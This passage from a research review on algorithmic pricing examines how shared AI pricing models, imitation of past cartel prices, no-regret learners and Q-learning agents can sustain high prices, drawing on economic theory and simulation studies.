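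In the January version, two sellers choose between a high and a low price, and a parameter r sets how profitable high prices are. At r = 1.5 the profits are exactly those of the two-price market, so all the numbers below use that value. Both sellers ask the same model what to charge and do as it recommends. In every round the model is in either a high-price mode or a low-price mode, which the sellers cannot see. Two quantities describe it:

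- The propensity, θ, is the probability that the model is in the high-price mode.
- The output fidelity, ρ, is the probability that a recommendation matches the mode. It runs from 0.5, where recommendations are coin flips, to 1, where they always match. Given the mode, the model draws each seller's recommendation separately.

After a batch of rounds, the provider retrains the model. It compares the average profit of sellers who received high recommendations with that of sellers who received low ones, and changes the propensity by the rule

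new log-odds of θ = old log-odds + step size × (average profit after "high" − average profit after "low").

This has the same form as the updating above, where the log-odds fell by 0.5 ÷ β at each training because the profit comparison was always −0.5. In this case, the comparison can be positive.

With a fidelity of 0.85 and a propensity of one half, the two sellers receive the same recommendation about three quarters of the time, which gives the following averages.

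| Recommendation | Rival also prices high | Average profit |
|---|---|---|
| High | 74.5% | 2.62 |
| Low | 25.5% | 2.38 |

Any seller told to price high would have earned 0.5 more by pricing low that same round, yet high prices seem to earn 0.24 more in the training data. The apparent gain comes from the rival's price, because a seller told to price high usually faces a rival who was told the same. A rival's high price adds 1.5 to a seller's earnings whatever the seller itself charges, and a seller told to price high is 49 percentage points more likely to face a high-priced rival. That difference adds 0.735 to the seller's average earnings, which more than offsets the 0.5 it loses by pricing high.

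In general, high prices look profitable in this market when the chance of facing a high-priced rival is more than 33⅓ percentage points higher after a high recommendation than after a low one. At a propensity of one half, that gap equals (2ρ − 1)², where ρ is the fidelity. The gap reaches one third when ρ is about 0.789, the threshold Cao and Hu derive.

Below the fidelity threshold, the propensity falls to zero from any starting point, and the market ends up competitive. Above it, there are two stable outcomes, and which one the market reaches depends on the starting propensity. At a fidelity of 0.85, a model that starts below 0.154 falls to zero, while one that starts above 0.154 settles at 0.846, where sellers price high about 74% of the time. The propensity stays below 1 because, when the model is nearly always in the high-price mode, the few sellers who receive a low recommendation almost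 always face a high-priced rival and do very well. At perfect fidelity these mismatches disappear, and the propensity rises to 1 from any starting point strictly between zero and one.

By the definitions used here, this is a start-dependent price. It doesn't require a penalty for departing from old prices, but the starting propensity acts as the prior, and existing prices could influence it. If a vendor first fits its model to a cartel's prices, the model's starting propensity would be above 0.154 almost by construction. Cao and Hu expect general-purpose language models to start high as well, because their training text describes how profitable coordinated pricing is. That is a guess about real models, and the theory doesn't depend on it.

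### How much data goes into each retraining

So far we have assumed that the provider compares profits without sampling error. Small batches make the comparison noisy, and chance can then move the propensity across the threshold between the two outcomes. Cao and Hu simulated 20 runs for each batch size, at a fidelity of 0.85 and a starting propensity of one half. With one round per batch, 15% of the runs ended at the high-price outcome. That share rose to 70% with four rounds, 95% with 16, and 100% with 64.

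They conclude that infrequent retraining makes high prices more likely, since providers that retrain every 6 to 12 months collect a lot of data in between. But their theorem shows that larger batches make whichever outcome the starting point favours more certain, so a model that starts below 0.154 becomes more reliably competitive. The range of starting points that leave the outcome uncertain shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the batch size. Infrequent retraining also delays the rise in prices. The simulations cover a thousand retrainings, which would take at least five hundred years at one every 6 to 12 months. Much of the movement comes early, though. Without noise, the propensity rises from 50% to 64% in four retrainings under the same settings.

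### What the shared-model result depends on

The result depends most on how the provider compares prices. Its estimate corrects for one recommendation being more common than the other, but not for rivals receiving matching advice. If the provider compared only sellers whose rivals charged the same price, it would find the true figure of −0.5 every time, and the propensity would fall at any fidelity below 1. At perfect fidelity, the sellers' prices never differ, so the provider cannot make this comparison.

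However, calling this a statistical mistake may be too generous to the provider. Each seller earns 1 more when both charge high prices than when both charge low ones, so a provider that wanted to raise its customers' combined profit would be right to favour high prices. The naive comparison leads the provider to the same choice without anyone intending to fix prices.

The high-price outcome also depends on sellers following the advice often enough. Cao and Hu model a seller that sometimes ignores its recommendation as one that replaces it with a coin flip, which is equivalent to lower fidelity. With a fidelity of 0.85, sellers must follow the advice at least 82% of the time to sustain the high-price outcome. Even with perfect fidelity, they must follow it at least 58% of the time. The model leaves out selective overrides. Real sellers who noticed the extra 0.5 would override high recommendations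 and keep the low ones.

The assumption about the hidden mode is also doubtful. Cao and Hu equate high fidelity with a low temperature, the setting that controls how random a language model's output is, and note that firms choose low temperatures to get consistent answers. But a model with no randomness in its output should give the same answer to the same question every time, so it would not switch between modes from round to round. Without such switches, there are no high and low recommendations to compare. Something else would have to vary for both sellers at once, such as the season or local demand, and the provider would then have to separate its effect from the effect of the price.

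The sellers in the model give the AI no history, so it cannot learn to undercut or retaliate. The model has only two sellers, and Cao and Hu leave open whether the threshold rises or falls with more. The provider also has to learn what its customers earned, or infer it from whether they keep taking the advice. This seems to describe a specialised pricing vendor with access to its clients' sales better than the maker of a general chatbot.

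According to the June version, anything that loosens the link between the model's propensity and the prices sellers charge, such as using different AI providers, pushes the market towards competition. How much different providers would help depends on how different their models are. Jo, Wilson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* that firms which train on similar data, or start from similar pretrained models, make correlated predictions even if they build their algorithms separately. In their model of personalised pricing, more correlation leaves consumers worse off.

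Hotels that separately copy the same incumbents are in a similar position. Their agents would raise and lower prices on the same nights because they learned the same pricing patterns. If each agent correctly estimates the effect of its own price on a given night, this correlation doesn't distort its learning, and the prior's effect on the price still wears off if the prior is updated, as before. If the agent instead evaluates prices by their results over the whole year, its high prices can look better than they are because its rivals' prices were also high on those nights.

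## Economic theory of tacit coordination and of copying rivals

An anchored price should fall once the penalty is gone, unless sellers also expect rivals to punish a price cut. Whether a copied price outlasts the penalty therefore depends partly on whether an agent that copies past prices also learns the punishments that sustained them.

### How a threat keeps a price high

Suppose both sellers in the two-price market follow the rule from the first section: price high until someone prices low, then price low forever. Let δ be the discount factor, the value today of one unit of profit earned in the next round. A seller that keeps its price high earns 3 in every round, worth

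3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3 ÷ (1 − δ).

A seller that cuts its price earns 3.5 once and 2 in every later round, worth 3.5 + 2δ ÷ (1 − δ). Keeping the price high is at least as good if

δ ≥ (3.5 − 3) ÷ (3.5 − 2) = 1/3.

The numerator is the one-round gain from cheating, and the denominator is a seller's profit while it cheats minus its profit during the punishment.

The sellers must also be willing to carry out the threat. They are willing here because a seller that expects its rival to price low forever does best by pricing low too. The punishment can also be temporary. If both sellers return to the high price after one round of low prices, a price cut gains 0.5 now and loses 1 in the next round, so the threat deters cuts only if δ is at least one half.

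*The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003) derives the same condition for sellers of identical products, where the seller with the lowest price gets every customer. With n sellers, δ must be at least 1 − 1/n. More sellers make collusion harder, because each has a smaller share to lose and more customers to win by cheating. Setting prices more often makes it much easier, because punishment follows sooner. At an interest rate of 5% a year, collusion is possible among up to 21 sellers if they set prices once a year, and among more than 7,000 if they set them daily. Impatience therefore rarely prevents collusion among sellers with pricing software.

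Entry can prevent collusion because, if an outsider might arrive at any time and charge the competitive price, a firm that undercuts its rivals has less future profit to lose. Ivaldi and colleagues show that with two incumbents and a 50% chance of such entry in each round, the minimum discount factor δ that sustains collusion rises from one half to two thirds. A newcomer that copies the incumbents' price takes some of their customers but doesn't eliminate their margin.

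### Noticing a price cut

Stigler (1964), in *A Theory of Oligopoly*, argued that enforcing a collusive price is mainly a problem of information, because sellers can only punish the price cuts they detect. If each secret discount has a 1% chance of being discovered by a rival, the chance that a rival discovers at least one is 63% after a hundred discounts and almost 100% after a thousand. A cheater will therefore favour a few large buyers, and its rivals will have to infer the cuts from the customers they lose.

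That inference is hard when there are few customers. In one of Stigler's examples, five sellers share 20 buyers, each of whom returns to its usual seller 95% of the time. Before a rival became suspicious, a cheater could take business from it worth about 11% of an average seller's sales. With 400 buyers, the figure falls to about 2%. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares the problem to a dice game. A player who expects to lose 30% of rounds may just be unlucky after losing 20 of 50, but should suspect the die after losing 400 of 1,000.

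Stigler predicted that collusion would work best against buyers who reveal the prices they are offered, such as governments that open sealed bids in public. Hotel rates on a booking site are about as visible as those bids, so a pricing agent can notice a rival's price cut almost immediately. Discounts negotiated privately with companies or tour operators are still hard to see.

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, studied collusion among firms that cannot tell cheating from weak demand. In their model, firms choose how much to produce and observe only the market price, which also depends on random changes in demand. Whenever the price falls below an agreed trigger, every firm switches to its one-shot equilibrium output for a fixed time, then returns to the lower, collusive output. No firm cheats in this model, and every firm knows this,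 but weak demand still occasionally sets off a price war. Firms go through with these price wars because cheating would otherwise be profitable.

Ivaldi and colleagues give a simpler version with two sellers, in which demand occasionally disappears for a round. A seller with no customers can't tell whether demand has disappeared or its rival has undercut it. If demand disappears in 10% of rounds and δ is 0.9, a two-round price war is long enough to deter undercutting. The sellers then spend about one round in six at war, or about one in fifty if demand disappears in only 1% of rounds.

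### How sellers settle on one price

Threats can support many outcomes besides the monopoly price. In the two-price market, patient sellers could price high in every round and earn 3 each. They could also take turns undercutting each other, for an average of 2.5 each, or both price high in two rounds out of three, for an average of 2.67. These outcomes illustrate the folk theorem, a family of results about repeated games. For pricing, it means that sellers can sustain any pair of prices that gives each at least its competitive profit, as Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024) summarise it in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*. Ivaldi and colleagues add that theory does not predict which of these equilibria a market will reach, or whether it will reach a collusive one.

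Without an agreement, sellers need a focal price, one that stands out enough for each seller to expect the others to choose it. Last year's price or a round number might do. *A Theory of Tacit Collusion* (Harrington, 2011) models sellers who have no focal price. They all understand that they will match any price increase, but not who should raise the price first or by how much. Their price rises and then settles below the best price they could have sustained.

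An imitation prior can supply the missing focal price. If several hotels train their pricing agents on the same past rates, the agents all start from the same price without any signalling. If a cartel set those rates, the agents start from a price that its members had to negotiate.

Sellers can still undercut a common starting price, however. Ivaldi and colleagues point out that a collusive price can be easy to settle on but hard to enforce.

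### Copying the price without the threat

An agent that copies a cartel's price may well fail to learn the punishments that enforce it, because a stable cartel rarely uses them. Green and Porter note that in models without uncertainty, the punishments that deter cheating "are never observed".

Suppose the incumbents in the two-price market have followed the permanent-punishment rule for 1,000 rounds, and both priced high in every round. An agent fitted to these data learns to price high after a round of high prices. The incumbents would have punished the first price cut, but none occurred, so the agent has no example of how to respond to one. If it keeps pricing high after a cut, a rival can undercut it in every round and earn 3.5 instead of 3, while the agent's profit falls to 1.5.

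Tang, Fang and colleagues (2024) proved a general version of this in *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning*. They studied a coordinator that recommends actions to several players and learns what to recommend by copying an expert. In the game they construct, the copy matches the expert exactly in every situation the expert reaches, yet a player who ignores the copy's recommendations can gain an amount that grows in proportion to the length of the game. Even unlimited data would not help, because the expert never reaches the situations that arise after a player ignores a recommendation.

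The learner needs either data covering those situations or an expert it can question. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) likewise finds that even perfect imitation guarantees little unless the data cover every situation, and *Learning Equilibria from Data* (2025) proves a similar limit for two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. A hotel that collects old rates from a booking site usually has neither such data nor a way to ask the former cartel how it would have responded to a price cut.

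However, these theorems show only that a copier may fail to learn the threat. It could still end up punishing price cuts in at least two ways.

The data may contain real price wars. In the example with disappearing demand, price wars took up a sixth of all rounds. The incumbents started them because they had no customers, but a booking site shows rates, not sales. An agent trained on rates alone could learn that low prices tend to last two rounds without learning what triggers them. A vendor that pools its clients' sales data could learn both.

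The other way is accidental, and arises because a fitted model has to give some probabilities even in situations it has never seen. Suppose it puts 99.9% on the high price after a rival prices high, but splits its probability evenly after a cut, for lack of data. With a penalty strength of β = 1, an agent that weighs only the current round's profit then prices high 99.8% of the time in ordinary rounds and 38% of the time after a cut. A rival that cuts gains 0.5 now but loses about 0.93 in the next round, because the agent is less likely to set the high price, which is worth 1.5 to the rival. Any rival with a discount factor above about 0.54 would do better not to cut. The agent's uncertainty therefore deters cuts even though it never learned to punish them. A model that extrapolated the high price to every situation would not deter cuts.

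### High prices without threats

Even a copier that never responds to anything may not bring prices down. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues study two sellers of an identical product that costs nothing to make. The seller with the lower price gets all the customers, who will pay up to 1, so the monopoly price is 1 and the competitive price is close to 0. One seller uses a no-regret algorithm, which over time earns almost as much as the best single fixed price would have earned against the same rival. The other commits at the start to a probability distribution over prices and draws from it in every round, whatever its rival does, so it cannot make threats.

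Suppose the committed seller draws its price uniformly at random between 0 and 1. If the learner charges x, it makes the sale with probability 1 − x and earns x(1 − x) on average, so it settles on a price of 0.5. Customers then pay 0.375 on average, far above the competitive level.

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues calculated numerically that a better distribution lets each seller earn about 1/e, or 0.37, which puts the average price near 0.74. The committed seller can achieve this by charging more than x with probability 1 ÷ (ex), for every x between 1/e and 1. The learner then earns exactly 1/e at any price in that range. A little extra weight near the top of the distribution can tip the learner towards a price just below 1. The committed seller then undercuts the learner in about 63% of rounds and also earns 1/e on average.

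If the learner meets a slightly stricter standard, called no swap regret, neither seller gains by switching to another algorithm. This standard means that the learner also could not have done better by replacing every use of one price with another. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues present this result as a counterexample to economists' common view that high prices come either from threats or from a failure to maximise profit. They attribute the high price to commitment.

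A frozen copy of old prices is also a commitment, but a copy of a stable cartel's prices is a poor one. If the copier always charges 1, the learner charges slightly less and takes every customer. The market price stays high, but the copier earns nothing, so its owner will presumably change the software. The committed seller in the example does well because its prices vary widely. A frozen copy is easier to sustain where products differ and the more expensive seller keeps some customers. In the earlier example of two hotels, the anchored hotel earned 27 instead of 32.

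The commitment must also last. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that prices fall to the competitive level if both sellers use common no-regret methods that favour whichever prices have done best on average so far. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* describes a proposal for regulators to require algorithms that provably reach competitive prices when everyone uses them. The commitment result implies that such a rule must bind every seller, because a single compliant learner can share near-monopoly profits with an exempt rival. The result also limits what regulators could achieve by banning threats. CURB, the method in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026), changes an agent's learning rule so that collusion sustained by threats cannot persist through training, but this guarantee does not cover a price sustained by commitment alone.

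### How many independent sellers it takes

Everything above concerns two sellers. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan, 2025) considers any number of AI agents that start in an equilibrium of the repeated game, possibly at the monopoly price. One seller then switches to a no-regret strategy, which represents a manager who sets prices by hand, trying whatever has worked best.

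Suppose N sellers in equilibrium share a monopoly profit of 1 equally, so each earns 1/N. A seller that switches to a no-regret learner can't earn more than 1/N, because the sellers were in equilibrium. But it earns at least as much as it would have at any fixed price x, and at that price it would have made the sale in every round in which all its rivals charged more than x. The rivals' lowest price can therefore exceed x in at most a fraction 1/(Nx) of the rounds. Adding up this limit over all values of x gives an average market price of at most (ln N + 1)/N.

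Collina and colleagues also derive a limit of M ÷ e^(M−1) for M sellers that all use no-regret strategies. This limit holds whatever the other sellers do, even if they are not in equilibrium. The table gives both limits as percentages of the monopoly price.

| | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One seller switches, by total number of sellers | 85% | 70% | 60% | 52% | 33% |
| Several sellers switch, by number that switch | 74% | 41% | 20% | 9% | 0.1% |

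These are the highest prices that could survive, and actual prices may be much lower. For example, if the rivals respond to any cut by pricing at zero forever, a single switch brings the price down to the competitive level.

Two exceptions matter for policy. The price can stay near the monopoly level if the seller that switches was already the most profitable. In one such equilibrium, that seller slightly undercuts everyone else and takes the whole market, while the others threaten only each other. The price can also stay high if the AI agents know who has switched and settle on new strategies in response, because they no longer have to hold down that seller's profit.

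The second row of the table applies to a town full of hotels that copy old rates, because frozen copies are unlikely to be in equilibrium. It suggests that a handful of hotels that learn from their own results could undo the effect of any number of copiers. If only one hotel learns this way, the copied price could survive. The limits also assume identical products, but guests prefer some hotels to others. A hotel with the only sea view could keep charging the old rate long after the others had cut theirs.

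Laboratory markets that mix people and algorithms have produced less consistent results. Collina and colleagues cite two experiments, by Normann and Sternberg (2022) and by Werner (2024), in which prices rose as more sellers used algorithms. In another, by Schauer and Schnurr (2023), mixed markets sometimes had lower prices than all-human markets because people and algorithms had difficulty coordinating.

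### Copying the most profitable seller

Copying the most profitable seller has nearly the opposite effect of copying typical prices, as Vega-Redondo (1997) showed in *The Evolution of Walrasian Behavior*.

The result concerns markets where firms choose how much to produce and all receive the same market price. Friedman, Huck and colleagues (2013) used such a market in *From Imitation to Collusion*. In the two-seller version, each unit costs 10 to make, the price is 120 divided by total output, and each seller receives a fixed 10 per period plus its sales profit. In the one-shot equilibrium, each produces 3 units, the price is 20 and each earns 40.

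Suppose one seller raises its output to 4. The price falls to 17.1 and the seller's profit falls to 38.6, but its rival, still producing 3, earns only 31.4. A rival that copies the most profitable seller now also produces 4, and both earn 30. As long as the price is above cost, whoever sells more earns more, so imitators keep raising output until each produces 6 and the price equals the cost of 10.

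They then stay there. If one seller cuts its output to 5, the price rises to 10.9 and both earn more than before, but the seller still producing 6 earns more than the one that cut, so nobody copies the cut. Economists call this outcome, where price equals cost, the Walrasian outcome. Imitators end up below the competitive price of 20 defined earlier because they compare themselves with their rivals and ignore how their own output lowers the price.

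Schipper (2004), in *Submodularity and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior*, extends the result to other games, including price competition between sellers of complementary products. Competing hotels sell substitutes, but the same reasoning applies to the two hotels from the previous section, whose competitive price is 4 and monopoly price is 6. Whenever their average price is above 3, the cheaper hotel earns more. If both hotels copied the higher earner, their prices would therefore drift down to 3, one unit below the competitive price.

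Copying the typical price doesn't push prices down in this way. If every seller moves towards the average of the others' prices regardless of profit, any price they all share will persist, including the monopoly price. An imitation prior fitted to posted rates copies typical prices in this sense, because the rates don't show which hotels made money.

Profit data would not necessarily solve the problem, because the most profitable hotel may owe its success to its location. *Imitation and the evolution of Walrasian behavior* (Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues, 2010) shows a related weakness in the theory of imitation. If firms' costs differ even slightly, the theory no longer predicts only the Walrasian outcome; it predicts that every outcome in which all firms produce the same amount occurs some of the time. A firm with lower costs can reduce its output a little and still earn the most, so the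 others copy the reduction. In the laboratory, though, markets with unequal costs still came close to the Walrasian outcome.

### Twelve hundred periods in the laboratory

Laboratory studies of imitation usually ran for about 50 periods and found very competitive markets. Friedman and colleagues ran theirs for 1,200 four-second periods. They put 72 students into markets of two or three sellers and regrouped them every 400 periods. The students saw everyone's output and profit but did not know how output determined profit.

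The table gives average profit per seller and the collusion index calculated from it. A negative index means sellers earned less than in the one-shot equilibrium.

| Periods | Profit, two sellers | Index | Profit, three sellers | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–50 | 27.8 | −42% | 19.3 | −16% |
| 1–400 | 40.5 | 2% | 22.1 | −5% |
| 401–800 | 54.6 | 50% | 24.0 | 3% |
| 801–1,200 | 56.6 | 57% | 29.9 | 26% |

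Within 25 periods, typical output was closer to the Walrasian level than to the one-shot equilibrium. After about 100 periods, output was falling, and it fell below the one-shot equilibrium level without pausing there. Many pairs came closer to full collusion than the averages suggest. In the last 400 periods, the median profit with two sellers was 68.5, and the joint maximum was 69 each. Groups of three colluded less and varied more.

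The students did not reach this outcome by working out the theory. In a paid quiz after some sessions, Friedman and colleagues asked twelve students from the two-seller markets whether a seller at the one-shot equilibrium would gain by doubling its output, and all twelve wrongly said yes.

The students changed whom they copied over time. In the first 50 periods, students in both kinds of market moved about 60% of the way towards the highest output in each period. By the last 50, they were less drawn to the highest output and moved a third to a half of the way towards their rivals' average. They also tended to repeat a change that had raised their profit and reverse one that had lowered it. When all the sellers in a market reduced output together, everyone's profit rose, so they kept reducing it. When one seller raised its output, the others soon followed, which took away its gain. With two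 sellers, the average spell of collusion grew from 24 periods in the first block to 174 in the last.

Matching rivals' current prices is therefore very different from matching their prices from years ago. In the two-price market, always repeating a rival's last price deters price cuts as strongly as permanent punishment does. A rival that cuts its price for one round gains 0.5, then loses 1.5 when it returns to the high price and is undercut, so a discount factor of one third is enough to keep it from cutting.

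An agent may learn this kind of matching from an imitation prior even if the incumbents never punished anyone. Competing hotels' rates tend to rise and fall together because their demand does, so a model that takes rivals' recent rates as an input will usually learn to set low rates after rivals do. Zhu and Chang's Hotel A, for instance, observed its rival's last three prices and would probably have followed a sudden cut. While the penalty for departing from the prior lasts, this habit gives rivals without such a penalty a reason to keep their prices high.

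## Simulations of learning agents that start from different policies

An agent that has learned to copy its rivals' pricing may stop doing so once it learns from profit alone. There is no direct test of this. The closest evidence comes from simulations in which sellers learn by trial and error from different starting policies.

### How Q-learning works

Most of these simulations use Q-learning. The agent keeps a table with a row for each situation and a column for each price. Each entry, or Q-value, estimates the total discounted profit from charging that price now and the best-looking prices afterwards. After each round, the agent updates the entry for the price it has just charged:

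new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit this round + δ × highest value in the next situation),

where α is the learning rate and δ is the discount factor. The agent usually charges the price with the highest value, but sometimes tries one at random.

The agent's table needs starting values before the first round. The entry for a price in a given situation changes only when the agent charges that price in that situation, so a price it never tries keeps its starting value. At a learning rate of 0.15, the starting value makes up 72% of an entry after two updates and less than 4% after twenty.

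### High prices backed by punishment

Earlier researchers had found high prices among Q-learning sellers, even when the sellers had no memory and so could not punish a price cut. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) tested whether punishment kept prices high. Most later work starts from their simulated market.

Two sellers with a cost of 1 each choose among 15 prices, from just below the competitive price to just above the monopoly price. Both remember the last round's prices, so there are 225 possible situations, and each seller's table has 3,375 entries, one for each price in each situation. The sellers begin by pricing at random and experiment less over time. A session ends when neither seller has changed its preferred price in any situation for 100,000 rounds.

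Calvano and colleagues tried 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration speed. The collusion index was between 70% and 90% for all of them, and 85% for the combination they studied most closely. The index fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four.

A test of whether the agents punish price cuts forced one trained agent to cut its price for a single round, then let both agents follow their learned strategies. In sessions where both had been charging 1.78, the rival responded by charging about 1.54, whatever the size of the cut. Prices usually returned to their old level within five to seven rounds. In more than 95% of cases, the agent that cut its price lost more from the response than it had gained from the cut.

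Two further checks support the view that expected punishment kept these prices high. When the agents had no memory, the index was only slightly above 12%, a level the coarse price grid could produce by itself. When a discount factor of 0.35 gave later rounds little weight, the index was 16%.

Both agents played best responses to each other in only about half of the sessions, although the average loss from failing to do so was just 0.2%. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found much larger gains from deviating in their Q-learning pairs, so not every high price that Q-learning produces is self-enforcing.

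### Slow learning and matching settings

With a mid-range learning rate and exploration speed, Calvano and colleagues' agents took an average of 850,000 rounds to settle, or about 24 years if they set a price every 15 minutes. Calvano and colleagues argue that profits start rising long before then, and that a firm could do much of the training in a simulator.

But agents that train in a simulator learn to coordinate with a particular partner. When Calvano and colleagues gave trained agents new partners and switched off random experiments, the index fell from 85% to about 20%. It then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original training time. Luo and colleagues, summarising this result and those of *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (2022), put the recovery at roughly 40,000 rounds, which would still take more than a year at one price every 15 minutes.

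Exploring for longer can also reduce agents' total earnings. In *Beyond Human Intervention*, Grondin, Charpentier and Ratz (2025) trained pairs of agents on a repeated prisoner's dilemma, which has the same structure as the two-price market. Agents that stopped exploring early did not reliably learn to cooperate, but after a million rounds they had earned about 17% more in total than agents that explored for longer and learned to cooperate.

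Grondin and colleagues mainly object that simulated sellers usually share the same learning settings, which real competitors acting independently would have no reason to do. When they gave the agents different settings, high profits for every seller became hard to reach. They suggest that sellers could overcome this difficulty by using the same pretrained algorithm or agreeing on settings. They also built a more complex agent that models its rivals' behaviour, and high prices returned without identical settings. The objection therefore applies more to simple Q-learning than to pricing agents in general.

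### Price cuts that nobody tries

Another objection is that the agents may not be colluding, and may simply have failed to learn that undercutting is profitable. *The Illusion of Collusion* (Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan, 2024) studied agents that see only their own past prices and profits. These agents cannot punish a rival because they don't know what it charged.

Suppose two such agents are identical and choose without randomness. In the two-price market, they charge the same price in every round, so neither ever observes the 3.5 it could earn by undercutting the other. Each earns 3 when both price high and 2 when both price low, so both settle on the high price. Douglas and colleagues prove that identical agents without randomness always end up at the high price. If both agents keep experimenting at random forever, they never settle on the high price in the long run. If the randomness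 fades, the outcome depends on which prices they happened to try together.

*Learning to Charge More* (Chica, Guo and Lerman, 2025) calculates a minimum probability that Q-learning sellers lock in a high price by accident when they remember the last round's prices. Each seller keeps an estimate of the long-run profit from each price in each situation. The sellers experiment until a deadline and then always charge the price with the highest estimate. A high price lasts forever if two conditions hold at the deadline. It has the highest estimate in the situations that matter from then on, and no other price has an estimate above the profit from charging the high price forever. Both conditions concern the sellers' estimates, so undercutting could still be profitable in the actual market.

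The two-price market shows how this can happen. Suppose both tables start at zero and the sellers experiment for two rounds. There is at least a 1 in 16 chance that both sellers price high both times. After a round of high prices, the high price then has a positive value in each table, while the low price still has a value of zero. Both sellers therefore keep pricing high and never find out what a low price would earn. They are just as likely to price low twice and lock in the low price in the same way.

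With 15 prices instead of two, the minimum probability that Chica and colleagues can guarantee is no more than 1 in 50,625. They call this bound crude because it counts only one of the ways the sellers could reach the high price. The bound proves that permanent high prices are possible without punishment, but it doesn't show how common they are.

In this example, the same starting table can lead to either price, so an investigator who reruns the training from different starting policies would need many runs of each to separate the effect of the starting policy from chance.

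Chica and colleagues also show that some starting tables make the high price certain. However, the proof requires the learning rates to add up to less than one quarter over the whole experimental phase. Two rounds at Calvano and colleagues' rate of 0.15 would exceed that limit, so the result covers only agents whose tables barely change during that phase.

This objection does not account for Calvano and colleagues' main result. Their agents tried each price in each situation about twenty times by random choice alone, and the forced price cuts did provoke a costly response. In a later paper that Chica and colleagues discuss, Calvano's group call high prices "genuine" collusion when punishment sustains them, and "spurious" when the agents have failed to find a profitable price cut. Chica and colleagues class their own permanent high prices as spurious.

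Prices also depend on what the agents learn from each round. Chica and colleagues cite simulations by Asker and colleagues (2022) in which agents that updated only their estimate for the price they had charged could keep prices close to the monopoly level. Agents that also updated their estimates for the other prices, using the profits those prices would have earned, priced competitively.

### Sellers that ignore their rivals

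A similar mistake can arise without Q-learning, when a seller estimates demand from its own prices and sales. In one two-seller market that *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* simulates, each seller's sales equal 2.5 minus its own price plus 0.4 times its rival's price, plus random noise. The competitive price is 1.56, and the price that maximises joint revenue is 2.08.

Suppose the two sellers' prices rise and fall together by equal amounts. A seller that raises its price by 1 would lose 1 unit of sales if its rival's price stayed fixed, but the rival's simultaneous increase offsets 0.4 of that loss. A seller that ignores its rival therefore concludes that it loses only 0.6. If both sellers choose the best price based on that estimate, they settle at 2.08, the collusive price. If their prices move independently, the sellers settle at 1.56.

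When the sellers' experiments fade out, prices can settle anywhere in a range that includes both the competitive and collusive levels. In most simulations where both sellers reduced their experiments at the same rate, prices ended above the competitive level. When one seller experimented much more than the other, final prices clustered around the competitive level. If both sellers keep experimenting steadily, prices reach the competitive level, but the experiments permanently cost the sellers some revenue.

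Sellers in this model also have a reason to stop ignoring each other, since a seller that includes rivals' prices in its demand model earns more than one that doesn't. Once all sellers include them, prices become competitive, so the high prices are fragile.

Hotels that have all copied the same old rates could make the same mistake, although the simulated sellers had no training data in common.

### What the starting values change

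Calvano and colleagues normally filled each agent's table with the profits it would earn against a rival that priced at random. They also tried starting values that assumed the rival always charged the competitive price, and others that assumed the rival permanently punished any price cut. These two starts gave the lowest index values, but both were still well above 70%.

The starting values made little difference because the agents explored so much. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) gives a related result for agents that never stop exploring. If a starting value is higher or lower than any profit stream the market could produce, repeated updates bring it into the possible range.

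Calvano and colleagues' agents reached high prices even when their starting values were set as if their rival priced competitively. So in a market like theirs, if agents trained on a cartel's pricing record charged high prices, that would not show that the record caused those prices.

Calvano and colleagues also set every starting value very high and switched off random experiments. When an agent first charged a price, it earned less than the starting value, so it moved on and tried the others. These agents learned to collude almost perfectly.

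The agents tried many prices, but this may be weak evidence against the poor-exploration objection because the two agents were identical, had the same starting values and broke ties in the same way. They presumably chose the same price in every round, like the identical agents that Douglas and colleagues describe, so neither would have seen the profit from undercutting the other. A simple check would be to give the two agents slightly different starting values.

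### Choosing among pretrained policies

Even if two policies can sustain a high price together, a firm might earn more with a different one. Luo and colleagues therefore treated the choice of pricing policy as a game. They pretrained 500 pairs of Q-learning agents in a market like Calvano and colleagues'. They sorted the resulting 1,000 policies by how much each earned with its training partner and against a rival that played the most profitable response to it.

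| Type of policy | Profit with its training partner | Profit against a best-responding rival |
|---|---|---|
| Less colluding | Bottom third | Middle third |
| Colluding | Top third | Bottom third |
| Robust colluding | Top third | Top third |

A colluding policy cooperates well with its training partner, but a clever rival can exploit it. A robust colluding policy also does well against such a rival.

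Each firm chose a type of policy and a learning rate of 0.5, 0.05 or 0.005 for adapting to its new rival. It could instead start from a random policy with a learning rate of 0.5, which made ten options in all. Luo and colleagues drew a policy of the chosen type for each firm, made sure the two had not trained together, and let them compete for 10,000 rounds, or about three months at one price every 15 minutes. They repeated this with many policies to estimate the profits from each pair of choices, then looked for Nash equilibria among these choices.

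When both firms had a cost of 1, both chose colluding policies with the fastest learning rate in one equilibrium, and the collusion index was about 70%. In another equilibrium, firms chose at random between that option and robust policies, and the index was about 50%. Fast learning helps a colluding policy because the policy can adapt before a rival exploits it for long. Robust policies tended to do better with slower learning, which preserves more of what they already do well.

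Random starting policies also reached about 65% when they faced each other. But most pretrained policies could exploit the random ones, so a firm would have its own reason to choose a pretrained policy. This partly answers the objection about identical settings, because the firms did not need to agree on an algorithm. Prices stayed high even though each firm could choose whatever was best for itself, at least among these ten options.

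When both firms' costs fell to 0.8, undercutting became more attractive and the collusion index declined. With only 3,000 rounds, or about a month, to adapt, firms shifted towards robust policies and also colluded less.

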